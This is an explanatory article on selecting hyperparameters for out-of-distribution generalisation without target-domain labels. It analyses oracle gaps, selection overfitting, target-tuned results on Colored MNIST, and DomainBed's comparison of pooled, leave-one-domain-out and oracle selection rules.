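# Choosing hyperparameters for out-of-distribution generalisation without target-domain results

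## What must be chosen, and what can be known when choosing

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay accurate on data that differ systematically from its training data. Many training methods aim to improve it, and nearly all of them have settings that training does not determine, such as a learning rate, the weight of a penalty or the number of training steps. People usually choose these hyperparameters by trying several values and keeping the ones that give the most accurate model. But measuring accuracy on the new kind of data requires labelled examples of it, and these methods are meant for situations in which such examples are missing.

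In a published experiment, the experimenter does have target-domain labels, because they are needed to score the finished model. It can be hard to tell whether those labels also influenced the choice of hyperparameters. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) complained that some researchers in the field don't report how they chose their hyperparameters. Readers of such a paper cannot rule out that the researchers used the test data, and may credit a method with a gain that came from tuning.

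### Hospitals as domains

Developers might train a model on images of tissue slides from a few hospitals to predict whether the tissue contains a tumour, and a different hospital might then use it. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes a task of this kind, Camelyon17-WILDS, with 455,954 examples from five hospitals. It is one of ten datasets in the benchmark, which covers shifts that arise in real applications.

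A domain is a distribution of examples with a common origin, here one hospital. Koh and colleagues describe all the data as a mixture of domains. The training distribution is the sum of q_d × P_d over the domains d, where P_d is the distribution of domain d and q_d is its share of the training data. The test distribution is the same sum with different shares, and that difference is the distribution shift. A source domain is one with labelled data for training. The target domain is the one on which people will evaluate or use the finished model.

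The standard way to train is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over all training examples, whichever hospital they came from. A hyperparameter is any setting fixed outside this minimisation, and a configuration is one full set of hyperparameter values. Training also produces checkpoints, copies of the model saved along the way, and choosing one amounts to choosing the number of training steps. A selection rule is a procedure that uses a table of scores to choose one configuration or checkpoint.

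Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the parameters on the training data, compute the scores for the selection rule on the validation data, and measure the selected model's accuracy on the test data.

### Why ordinary validation works, and when it stops working

Suppose the developers have trained one model with one configuration, and its true accuracy on the validation distribution is A. Each validation slide is classified correctly with probability A, so the model's accuracy on N slides has expected value A and standard error √(A(1 − A)/N). For a model that is 90% accurate, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points with 400 slides and 0.15 with 40,000. If the test slides come from the same distribution, the expected test accuracy is also A. A ranking by validation accuracy is then a ranking by test accuracy plus some noise, and more labels reduce the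 noise. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, illustrated this on artificial data whose true error they could compute. Averaged over 100 random validation sets of 64 examples, the validation error varied with the hyperparameters in almost the same way as the true error.

If the slides come from a new hospital, the validation average still converges on A, the accuracy at the training hospitals, but the developers want to know the accuracy at the new one. In an invented example, tumour slides at the training hospitals happen to have a darker stain, while staining at the new hospital is unrelated to diagnosis. A configuration with a weak penalty produces a model that relies on the stain and reaches 96% accuracy at the training hospitals but 78% at the new hospital. One with a strong penalty produces a model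 that reaches 94% and 88%. The stain is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the source data but not, or not in the same way, in the target data. Validation at the training hospitals picks the first model, and collecting more slides there makes that choice more certain.

Theory is of limited help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, under which the target error is at most the source error plus a measure of how far the two domains diverge. Both of the invented models could satisfy this bound, whichever had the lower target error. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that selection needs its own assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data, and they regard it as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model.

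### Settings and levels of information

Researchers distinguish several settings by the kind of shift and by the data available for training. In domain generalisation, the training data contain nothing from the target domain, and the goal is usually a low average error there. Domain adaptation adds unlabelled examples from the target, such as slides from a new hospital without their diagnoses. Under subpopulation shift, every target domain appears in the training data and only the proportions change. The usual goal is then to reduce the error in the domain where it is highest, because the model must also work well for rare domains, such as a small clinic that supplied 2% of the training slides. Some problems combine domain generalisation with subpopulation shift. For satellite images, Koh and colleagues test on later years than those in the training set (new domains) and also aim for good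 accuracy in every region (old domains, some of them rare).

These names specify what data the training step may use, but not what the selector, the person or program that applies the selection rule, may use. A method can train without target examples and still have its penalty weight chosen using target labels, so it helps to list the selector's information separately.

| What the selector has | In the hospital example | What the selector can compute |
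|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | Diagnosed slides from the training hospitals | Accuracy at hospitals the model knows, or at each training hospital in turn after training without it |
| Labels from a third domain | Diagnosed slides from a hospital that takes no part in training or in later use | Accuracy under a real shift, though a different one |
| Group labels | A record of the stain on each diagnosed validation slide | Accuracy for each combination of diagnosis and stain |
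| Unlabelled target inputs | Slides from the new hospital, without diagnoses | Indirect signs, such as how confident the model is on them |
| Target labels | Diagnosed slides from the new hospital | Target accuracy itself |

When only source labels are available, the simplest rule is pooled source validation, which pools the held-out examples from all source domains and picks the configuration with the highest accuracy on them. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each source domain in turn, trains on the rest, scores the model on the held-out domain, and picks the configuration with the best average score. DomainBed, the testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released, implements both rules, as well as selection on target labels. A validator is a score that ranks models by their expected target performance without using target labels. Most validators come from work on domain adaptation.

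Group labels keep the rows of the table from forming a strict order. A group is usually a label combined with a spurious attribute, such as "tumour, pale stain", and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In a pure subpopulation shift, where the groups account for the whole shift, target accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the target data. A selector with group labels on source validation data can then compute everything that target labels would have provided, so having no target data may be only a slight restriction.

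A target-selected result, or oracle result, comes from a configuration chosen with labelled target data. Nobody could obtain it in deployment under the conditions the method claims to handle. The oracle gap is the target accuracy of a configuration chosen this way minus that of one chosen by a rule a deployer could use.

### What selection gains

How large should one expect that gap to be? A simple model gives a usable answer. Let a selector try n configurations, and let each have a selection score S and a target accuracy T. Treat the n pairs as independent draws from one bivariate normal distribution, in which T has mean μ and standard deviation σ and the correlation between S and T is ρ. A configuration whose score lies z standard deviations above the average then has an expected target accuracy of μ + ρσz. The selector takes the highest score. Write m_n for the expected maximum of n standard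 normal draws. The chosen configuration's expected accuracy is μ + ρσ × m_n, and so

gain over the average configuration = ρ × σ × m_n.

The post *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general integral for quantities like m_n. For the maximum it reduces to

m_n = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

with φ the standard normal density, Φ its cumulative distribution function, and x running over the whole real line. Numerically, m_n is about 1.16 for n = 5, 1.87 for n = 20 and 2.51 for n = 100.

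A selector who knows target accuracy exactly has ρ = 1 and gains σ × m_n. The oracle gap is the difference between this gain and the ρ × σ × m_n gained by a selector with correlation ρ, which is (1 − ρ) × σ × m_n.

Suppose 20 configurations have target accuracies with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a source-based rule's scores correlate with target accuracy at 0.5. Selecting by the rule gains an expected 0.5 × 2 × 1.87 = 1.87 points over the average configuration, where the factor 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 standard normal draws. Selecting on the target gains 3.73 points. The difference, the oracle gap, is 1.87 points, which equals the rule's gain only because the correlation is 0.5. If a paper tunes its new method on the target and its baseline by the rule, the new method will appear 1.87 points better even when the two methods are equally good.

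More searching widens the gap, to 2.51 points with 100 configurations instead of 20. If both methods use target selection but one tries 100 configurations and the other five, the first gains 2.69 points more from its larger budget alone. A method that is sensitive to its hyperparameters has a large σ, so it gains more from target labels than a less sensitive method with the same average. If ρ is negative, as it can be when a spurious feature dominates the source data, selecting on source data does worse than picking at random, and each extra configuration makes the result worse.

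The assumptions are doubtful, because configurations on a grid are not independent draws and accuracies near 100% are not normally distributed. A few configurations that fail outright can also inflate both σ and ρ without making it easier to choose among the good ones. This is probably the most serious problem in practice, since selection concerns only the top of the ranking and ρ describes the whole ranking.

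In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) measured the target accuracy of all 64 configurations in a pool on eight tasks from two image benchmarks, VLCS and Office-Home. The rank correlation between pooled source validation and target accuracy averaged 0.806 on VLCS and 0.941 on Office-Home, far above the 0.5 in the worked example. Depending on the task, the best configuration beat the median one by 2.8 to 9.5 points. Choosing by pooled source validation gave an average regret of 0.943 points, where regret is the target accuracy of the best configuration in the pool minus that of the chosen one. With the best-minus-median distance as σ × m_n and the overall mean correlation of 0.874, the formula predicts a regret of roughly 0.3 to 1.2 points, which is about the right size.

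Correlation is less reliable for ranking selection rules against each other. In the same pools, leave-one-domain-out validation had a mean correlation of 0.824 and a regret of 2.063 points. A variant that subtracts the standard deviation across domains had a lower correlation (0.747) but also a lower regret (1.161 points). Zaveri warns that a high correlation over a whole pool does not guarantee a good choice near the top.

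### Selection overfitting

The selected configuration's validation score tends to overestimate its true accuracy. Each score is true accuracy plus random error, and the highest-scoring configuration tends to have a positive error. Selection causes this bias even when the validation data would give an unbiased score for any configuration fixed beforehand.

We can calculate the size of this effect with the normal model. Suppose the true accuracies of 20 configurations have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a validation set of 400 slides adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points, and the winner's expected score is 1.87 × 2.5 = 4.67 points above the average. Its expected true accuracy is only 2.99 points above the average. The other 1.68 points are luck and will not recur on fresh slides. If all configurations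 are scored on the same 400 slides, their errors are partly shared and the inflation is smaller. The noise also lowers the correlation between score and true accuracy to 2/2.5 = 0.8, even without distribution shift.

Cawley and Talbot showed that continued selection can make a classifier worse. They generated 1,000 artificial training sets of 64 examples and, on each, tuned a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to reduce its cross-validation error, which is measured by holding out each part of the data in turn for validation. The cross-validation error fell at every step, but the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because further tuning fitted chance features of the sample.

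The danger grows with less data and more hyperparameters. On thirteen standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the classifier, one with a single scale setting for all input features and one with a separate setting for each feature. The second version includes the first as a special case, so its best configuration can never be worse, but it was significantly better on only one dataset. On a heart-disease dataset, the extra settings improved the selection criterion from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better), while the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%.

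They also measured how reported results change when researchers tune once on all the data and then run cross-validation with the settings fixed. This made the error look lower on all thirteen datasets than tuning again inside each fold. On the breast-cancer data the difference was 1.19 points, while three competing classifiers, each evaluated properly, were within 0.22 points of one another. Differences of that size between methods mean little unless the test data were kept out of the tuning.

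Under distribution shift, this bias comes on top of the oracle gap. Testing the winner on fresh slides from the training hospitals would correct its source score but would not measure its accuracy at the new hospital. An experimenter who selects on 400 labelled slides from the new hospital and reports accuracy on the same 400 has both problems. With the figures above, the reported gain over the average configuration is 4.67 points, of which 2.99 are real. Even those 2.99 points depend on labels that a deployer would not have.

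## Colored MNIST, where the test environment chose the hyperparameters

In the invented hospital example, relying on the stain lowered accuracy at the new hospital by ten points. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a dataset where the same kind of mistake lowers accuracy by 65 points. Many later papers on spurious features test their methods on it. Selecting a model is hard here because the wrong one scores highest on all the usual measures of source-data accuracy.

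The raw material is MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues label an image 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4 and 1 if it shows a digit from 5 to 9. They then flip each label with probability 25% and treat the result as the correct answer, so the shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time. Finally they colour each image red or green. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in the first source domain and 90% in the second, but in only 10% in the target domain. (They call the domains environments.)

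### Source accuracy ranks the models backwards

One classifier might look only at colour and another only at shape. Their expected accuracies follow directly from the construction:

| Classifier | First source domain | Second source domain | Both sources pooled | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Using shape as well as colour would not raise a network's accuracy in the source domains. When the two cues disagree, colour is more often right in both domains, so always following colour gives the highest accuracy there.

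Pooled source validation selects the colour classifier, with 85% accuracy, over the shape classifier, with 75%. Leave-one-domain-out validation also selects the colour classifier, which scores 80% or 90% on one source domain when trained on the other, again averaging 85%. Selecting by accuracy on the worse source domain gives the same result, with 80% for colour and 75% for shape.

A model between the two extremes, which follows colour on a random share a of the images and shape on the rest, has an accuracy of 75 + 10a on the pooled sources and 75 − 65a on the target. Target accuracy therefore falls by 6.5 points for each point gained on the sources. In the normal model of the previous section, this is a correlation of −1, the worst possible case.

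The colour classifier's accuracy differs by ten points between the two source domains, while the shape classifier's stays the same. A selector could use this difference by subtracting k standard deviations across domains from each classifier's average accuracy. The colour classifier would then score 85 − 5k and the shape classifier 75, so the rule would pick shape for any k above 2. But the source data don't determine how large k should be. Colour is the better choice for any target in which it agrees with the label more than 75% of the time, and source domains at 80% and 90% cannot rule out a target at 85%. Choosing shape therefore requires either target labels or an assumption about the target. Arjovsky and colleagues make such an assumption by aiming for a low loss in the worst of all possible domains, including unobserved ones.

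### The invariance penalty

Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), builds the clue into training. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ as the average loss in source domain e, the objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the condition that, in every source domain e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

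The sum is the ordinary training loss. A representation meets the condition only if the same classifier is the best possible in every source domain. Colour doesn't meet it, because a red image has label 1 with probability 80% in one domain and 90% in the other, so the best predicted probability differs. Shape does, because it matches the label 75% of the time in both domains.

Enforcing the condition exactly would mean solving a second optimisation problem inside the first. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

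minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

Φ is the whole model. It outputs one number, whose sign gives the predicted label and whose size gives the confidence. The factor w is a dummy multiplier on this output, fixed at 1. The derivative measures how fast the loss in domain e would change if the output were scaled up or down, and it is zero when rescaling would not lower that loss. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

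The shape classifier has a lower objective than the colour classifier only if λ exceeds about 19. Suppose the colour classifier outputs +c for red and −c for green, and the loss is logistic. The best c is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the first source domain and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in the second, so no useful value of c removes the penalty in both. At c = 1.73, the best value for the pooled data, the two losses add up to 0.845 and the two squared derivatives to 0.0150. The shape classifier's best c is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in both domains, which gives a total loss of 1.125 and no penalty. The threshold for λ is the difference in total loss divided by the colour classifier's summed squared derivatives, or 0.279/0.0150.

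A large weight can also keep the model outputting roughly zero for every image, so that it predicts nothing. The penalty is also zero when every output is zero, and a newly initialised network starts near that point. The usual remedy is to train with ERM first and switch the penalty on later. According to notes in *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reimplementation on GitHub, the original code keeps the penalty at zero for some iterations and then jumps to the high value. The reimplementer had raised the penalty gradually, could not get stable training, and asked readers for better hyperparameters.

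Someone must therefore choose at least the penalty weight, the step at which the penalty starts and the step at which training stops.

### Which data chose the settings

Over ten runs, Arjovsky and colleagues report these average accuracies:

| Model | Source domains | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images (reference) | 73.5% | 73.0% |

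The greyscale model cannot use colour, so its accuracy is roughly what a successful method could reach. ERM's 87.4% is above 85%, the highest expected accuracy for any rule based on colour and shape on fresh source images, which suggests that the network had memorised some of the flipped labels.

The paper doesn't say how its authors chose the settings for this experiment. For a separate experiment with simulated linear data, they chose λ by cross-validation on one of the three training domains. That method is very unlikely to have produced the published Colored MNIST result. ERM is IRM with λ = 0, and its source accuracy is 16.6 points higher, so selecting by source accuracy would have rejected the published configuration if the candidates included a small λ. Scripts built on the original code set the learning rate and weight regularisation to more than ten decimal places, which suggests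 a random search but doesn't show which data were used to score it.

Later papers are more open about tuning on the test environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) strikes through some of its Colored MNIST accuracies and explains that they came from tuning on the test set. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) gives Colored MNIST as its example of unrealistic selection, in which the test environment guides hyperparameter tuning or early stopping. Together with the arithmetic, these accounts make selection on the target by far the most likely explanation. When Krueger and colleagues used pooled source validation in DomainBed instead, the differences between ERM, IRM and their own method on this dataset shrank to 0.3 points.

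Target information can also pass from one paper to the next through reused hyperparameters. Krueger and colleagues' method, V-REx, adds β times the variance of the source-domain losses to their sum. For Colored MNIST, they reused all of Arjovsky and colleagues' hyperparameters and replaced only the penalty. V-REx reached 68.7% on the target, against 66.9% for IRM, a difference smaller than IRM's reported spread of 2.5 points. Even if Krueger and colleagues never looked at the target labels themselves, they would have benefited from hyperparameters that someone else had probably chosen using those labels.

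The practice has outlasted the criticism. For their benchmark, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, select on the test domain for Colored MNIST but use pooled source validation for several other datasets. They point out that researchers have not agreed on a selection method. They also give a measure of what makes this dataset unusual. Their "correlation shift" captures how much the relation between a feature and the label changes among feature values that occur in both training and test data. If p and q are the training and test distributions and z the feature, it is

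½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz,

on a scale from 0 to 1. For colour in Colored MNIST, with red and green equally common, the conditional probabilities change by 0.75 for each label, and the measure comes to 0.75. New feature values, which Ye and colleagues call "diversity shift", play no part, since both colours appear everywhere.

### Sensitivity to the schedule

In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022), Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou varied the number of ERM pretraining epochs for nine methods, including IRMv1 and V-REx. For each number, they tried five penalty weights and chose the weight and the stopping epoch using target accuracy.

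Without pretraining, all nine methods failed at all five weights. IRMv1 reached 54.0% accuracy and V-REx 53.1%, little better than guessing, even though the best run was chosen using target labels. With the best amount of pretraining, they reached 68.9% and 69.3%. Too much pretraining could lower accuracy by more than 20%. The best amount followed no consistent pattern across methods, so a developer without target labels would have no obvious way to find it.

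The same authors looked for the cause in a simplified problem with two binary features, which Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* In this problem, penalties were low near zero output, as in the calculation above, and the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one was difficult. This explains why ERM pretraining helps and why its effect is hard to predict.

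In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues first trained networks on images without colour, so that the networks relied only on shape, the correct feature. They then continued training on the coloured images with six of the methods, each at its largest penalty weight. Target accuracy fell as the networks came to rely on colour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalties may be too weak, or that they may allow solutions that satisfy them while still using colour. In either case, the result depends heavily on when training stops. An experimenter with target labels can stop before target accuracy falls, but source accuracy would rise as the networks shifted to colour.

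Overfitting is another possible explanation. Lin (2022) argues in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM turns into ERM once the network overfits. If the network predicts every training label correctly and with high confidence, the loss in each source domain is close to zero and rescaling the output hardly changes it. The penalty then vanishes whichever features the network uses. In Lin's experiments, a slightly larger network or a smaller training set was enough to make IRM methods much worse. Network size is therefore another hyperparameter to choose, although most papers don't treat it as one.

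Krueger and colleagues measured how rare good configurations can be. They made three harder variants of Colored MNIST in which the source domains also differ in their mix of classes, digits or shades, and tried 340 random configurations at each level of difference. When the domains differed strongly, IRM never exceeded 50% accuracy on the target, while V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three variants. This comparison between methods is fair because target labels are used only to score the models, not to select among them. The results also mean that a randomly chosen V-REx configuration would usually do no better than chance.

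### The case for selecting on the target

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced Colored MNIST to check that IRM can learn a nonlinear invariant predictor. For that purpose, it is enough that some configuration trained on source data alone learns to use shape, and target labels are a reasonable way to find that configuration. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, take a similar position in their DomainBed paper. They call a method without a selection rule incomplete but accept that it can be a stepping-stone in research, provided that researchers say which results were selected using target data and don't compare them with baselines tuned in another way.

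Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this defence. Their ERM baseline reached only 27.3% on the target under the same conditions, so target selection alone cannot explain IRMv1's lead of roughly 40 points, and the penalty must contribute to it. But when training continued from the solution based on shape, their networks moved away from it, so a high score may reflect stopping at the right time more than a stable solution. The original results show that IRM can reach a model that mostly ignores colour, but they don't show that a developer without target results would get that model. It was also misleading to call the target "the new unseen test environment" if its labels were used to choose the settings.

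Zhang and colleagues also selected hyperparameters on the target environment. They say this is hard to avoid with such a small dataset, and that it works against their own proposal, which is to start the methods from a richer set of features so that the number of pretraining epochs need not be chosen. The competing ERM start had 625 combinations to choose from (five pretraining lengths, five penalty weights and 25 stopping points), while theirs had 125. By the reasoning of the previous section, selecting with target labels helps the ERM start more, because its pool of combinations is larger and more variable. The comparison between the two starts is therefore conservative, though the accuracies themselves are still target-selected.

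Knowing how the dataset works is also a form of target information. Some methods are designed to learn the second-easiest feature, which on Colored MNIST is shape. Zhang and colleagues tested one of these methods, PI, on a version with the noise changed so that shape predicts the label better than colour does. PI fell from 70.9% to 51.0%, while ERM, trained on top of their richer features, rose from 35.6% to 71.7%. PI's design could suit the original dataset even if no target labels were used to tune it.

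### Tuning on another dataset

Krueger and colleagues themselves call access to the test environment inappropriate in domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that Krueger and colleagues suggested choosing hyperparameters on an external dataset with several labelled domains instead. The developer trains every configuration on that dataset, keeps the one that performs best across all its domains, and uses it unchanged on the dataset of interest. The target labels in the dataset of interest remain unused until the final test.

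In a similar experiment with simulated robots, Krueger and colleagues added spurious features to the robots' observations and tuned the hyperparameters on one task, cartpole_swingup, to avoid overfitting. V-REx then did better than both IRM and ERM on two other tasks, walker_walk and finger_spin, over ten runs. This is better evidence for V-REx than its 68.7% on Colored MNIST, although the three tasks come from one suite and may be unusually similar.

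Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the approach is only as good as the relation between the two datasets. For Colored MNIST, suppose the external dataset consists of coloured pictures of clothing with the same 25% label noise. Tuning will favour a strong penalty if colour agrees with the label in 10% of cases in that dataset's held-out domain, and no penalty if it agrees in 85%. Whoever picks the external dataset has to guess which of these the real target resembles, because the source data can't be used to determine it.

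Hyperparameter values that work on one dataset may not work on another, even when the kind of shift is the same. For IRMv1 and V-REx, Zhang and colleagues searched penalty weights from 1,000 to 100,000 on Colored MNIST but from 0.5 to 1,000 on the Camelyon17 hospital slides. For CLOvE, another of the methods, they searched weights a thousand times smaller on their modified Colored MNIST than on the original. These are search ranges, not chosen values, but they suggest that experienced users expect the right weight to change by orders of magnitude, even between two versions of one dataset.

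## DomainBed and its three selection rules

A developer with neither target labels nor a second dataset known to resemble the target must choose hyperparameters using source-domain labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz examined how useful domain generalisation algorithms are in that position. They tested popular algorithms with the same networks, data and number of configurations, then selected a configuration for each algorithm in three different ways. ERM, tuned as carefully as the other algorithms, did about as well as any of them.

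The DomainBed paper has two editions. The July 2020 edition compares nine algorithms, and the 2021 edition, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports a rerun of the study with fourteen. Some results differ by several points, so figures from the two editions are not directly comparable.

### The selection rule as part of the algorithm

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat the choice of hyperparameters as part of learning, whereas many researchers had treated it as a detail of experimental design. Their reason is that the line between parameters and hyperparameters is arbitrary. One could call any weight in a network a hyperparameter, and finding its value would then count as model selection.

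Different algorithms make different assumptions about how source and target are related, and a selection rule can contradict the assumption of the algorithm it is used with. On Colored MNIST, for example, the penalty in invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is useful only if the relation between colour and label may change in the target domain, but choosing the penalty weight by source accuracy makes sense only if that relation stays roughly the same. An algorithm's designers know which assumption they made, so the paper's first recommendation is that a domain generalisation algorithm "should be responsible for specifying a model selection method".

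The second recommendation is that researchers say when a result depends on target labels and state a policy that limits access to the target domain. Without a limit, an experimenter could use target labels to choose every weight of the network, which would be supervised training on the target domain.

DomainBed does not follow the first recommendation, since it applies the same three rules to every algorithm. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention that other researchers had proposed more specific rules, such as selecting by the full training loss, including the penalty, or using a rule derived for one algorithm. A poor result in DomainBed can therefore mean either that the algorithm is poor or that none of the three rules suits it.

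### The three procedures

PACS, one of the seven datasets, has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: art, cartoons, photos and sketches. Suppose sketches are the target. DomainBed first splits each of the four domains at random into a large part with 80% of the images and a small part with 20%. It also draws 20 random hyperparameter configurations. Under every selection rule, the results table reports accuracy on the large part of the sketches.

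For pooled source validation, the experimenter trains a model with each configuration on the large parts of art, cartoons and photos. The experimenter then combines the three small parts into one validation set and selects the model with the highest accuracy on it. This rule assumes that source and target examples follow similar distributions.

Leave-one-domain-out validation needs three extra models for each configuration. The first trains on cartoons and photos and is scored on art, and the other two leave out cartoons and photos in the same way. The experimenter averages the three scores, picks the configuration with the best average and uses it to train a final model on all three source domains. The method assumes that source and target domains are all drawn from one distribution over domains, and that the goal is high average accuracy over that distribution. In this example, the sample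 from that distribution contains three domains. Leaving out two domains at a time is possible, but it would require many more models and add a hyperparameter, the number of domains to leave out.

Target selection uses the same trained models as pooled source validation but scores them on the small part of the sketches. It needs no assumption about how source and target are related, because it measures target accuracy directly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark. The final accuracy comes from different sketches than those used for selection, so it doesn't include the luck that inflates the selected model's validation score. Target selection still has the advantage of using target labels.

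### Limits on the oracle

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow the oracle one query per configuration, or 20 queries for each algorithm and target. They train every model for the same fixed number of steps and query only the last checkpoint, which prevents them from using target labels to choose a stopping point. That choice mattered a great deal on Colored MNIST.

Limiting the oracle to one checkpoint per run considerably reduces its options. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026), which compares ways of choosing checkpoints in DomainBed, saves 51 checkpoints per training run. With access to all of them, an oracle would have 1,020 candidates from 20 runs instead of 20, although neighbouring checkpoints are very similar.

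An oracle result can also understate what selection could achieve, because only the source-based rules allow choosing an earlier checkpoint. In the July 2020 edition, ERM reaches 67.5% on Office-Home under pooled source validation and 67.1% under target selection.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried limiting the number of labelled target images instead of the number of queries, and found the variance of the results unacceptably high. This is unsurprising, because with 50 target images and models that are about 85% accurate, the standard error of a validation score is 5 points. If the configurations' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation between score and true accuracy is 0.37. A source-based rule with a correlation of 0.5 would choose better than validation on these 50 images. The small part of a PACS domain has about 500 images on average, which reduces the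 standard error to 1.6 points and raises the correlation to 0.78.

They mention a third option from differential privacy, a set of techniques for releasing statistics without revealing much about individual records. The benchmark could add random noise to each accuracy before the experimenter sees it, which would allow more queries while limiting what each one reveals.

A larger experiment in the ICLR edition shows how much the query limit matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 100 configurations of ERM on PACS instead of 20. Average accuracy hardly moved under pooled source validation, from 85.5% to 85.2%, but rose from 86.7% to 88.0% under target selection. The oracle gap grew from 1.2 to 2.8 points. This is more than the factor of about 1.3 that the normal model predicts, but each figure has an uncertainty of several tenths of a point. They concluded that more than 20 trials do not improve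 results significantly. That holds for the source-based rule, the one that matters to a deployer, but probably not for the oracle.

### The experiment

The fourteen algorithms in the ICLR edition include ERM, IRM and V-REx, the variance penalty of Krueger and colleagues. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of a network's features, and MMD matches the feature distributions using a more general measure of distance. DANN matches them by training a second network to predict the domain from the features, while training the first to make that prediction harder. Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, and Mixup trains on blends of examples from different domains.

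Besides Colored MNIST and PACS, the datasets are:

- Rotated MNIST, with handwritten digits turned by six different angles;
- VLCS, with photos from four collections;
- Office-Home, with 65 kinds of object in four styles;
- TerraIncognita, with wild animals that camera traps photographed at four locations;
- DomainNet, with 586,575 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles.

Each domain serves as the target once, which makes 31 targets. For every algorithm and target, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random configurations, which also varied the settings that all algorithms share, such as the learning rate. They repeated the entire study three times with new configurations, new initial weights and new data splits. The standard errors in their tables therefore include variation from the random search. The usual practice of repeating only the chosen configuration leaves this variation out.

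The experiments in the ICLR edition required training 58,000 models. Pooled source validation and target selection use the same 14 × 31 × 20 × 3 = 26,040 models. Most of the rest were presumably the extra models for leave-one-domain-out validation, which needs by far the most training of the three rules.

### ERM as a tuned baseline

In the July 2020 version, ERM with pooled source validation beat the best published average accuracy on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list one. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7%, compared with a published best of 84.5%. They attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes in the training images) and careful tuning.

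By the ICLR edition, a new method called RSC had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS, compared with 85.5% for ERM. The paper's claim was now about the average over the four datasets, which was 81.9% for ERM and 81.6% for the best competitor on each dataset. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC in DomainBed, it reached only 85.2% on PACS under pooled source validation. Selecting on the target with the limited oracle raised this to 86.2%, still 1.6 points below the published figure and half a point below ERM under the same rule. The limited oracle cannot explain the whole difference, so other implementation choices or a less restricted use of the target must have contributed.

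The network matters more than any algorithm in the study. Replacing the 18-layer ResNet used in some earlier work with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average accuracy on five datasets by 3.7 points, while data augmentation added 0.5. Part of ERM's advantage over older published results therefore comes from the larger network. That advantage does not show that the older methods would lose to ERM on equal terms, so the comparison inside DomainBed is more informative.

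### What the averages hide

These are the accuracies of ERM and IRM in the July 2020 edition, in per cent, averaged over the target domains of each dataset:

| Dataset | ERM, pooled | ERM, leave-one-domain-out | ERM, target-selected | IRM, pooled | IRM, leave-one-domain-out | IRM, target-selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
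| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 | 84.4 | 82.9 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 44.0 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 | 35.7 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

Of the algorithms compared with ERM, CORAL has the highest average under pooled source validation, at 67.2%, which is 0.2 points above ERM. MMD has the highest average of these algorithms under the other two rules, at 64.7% and 69.4%.

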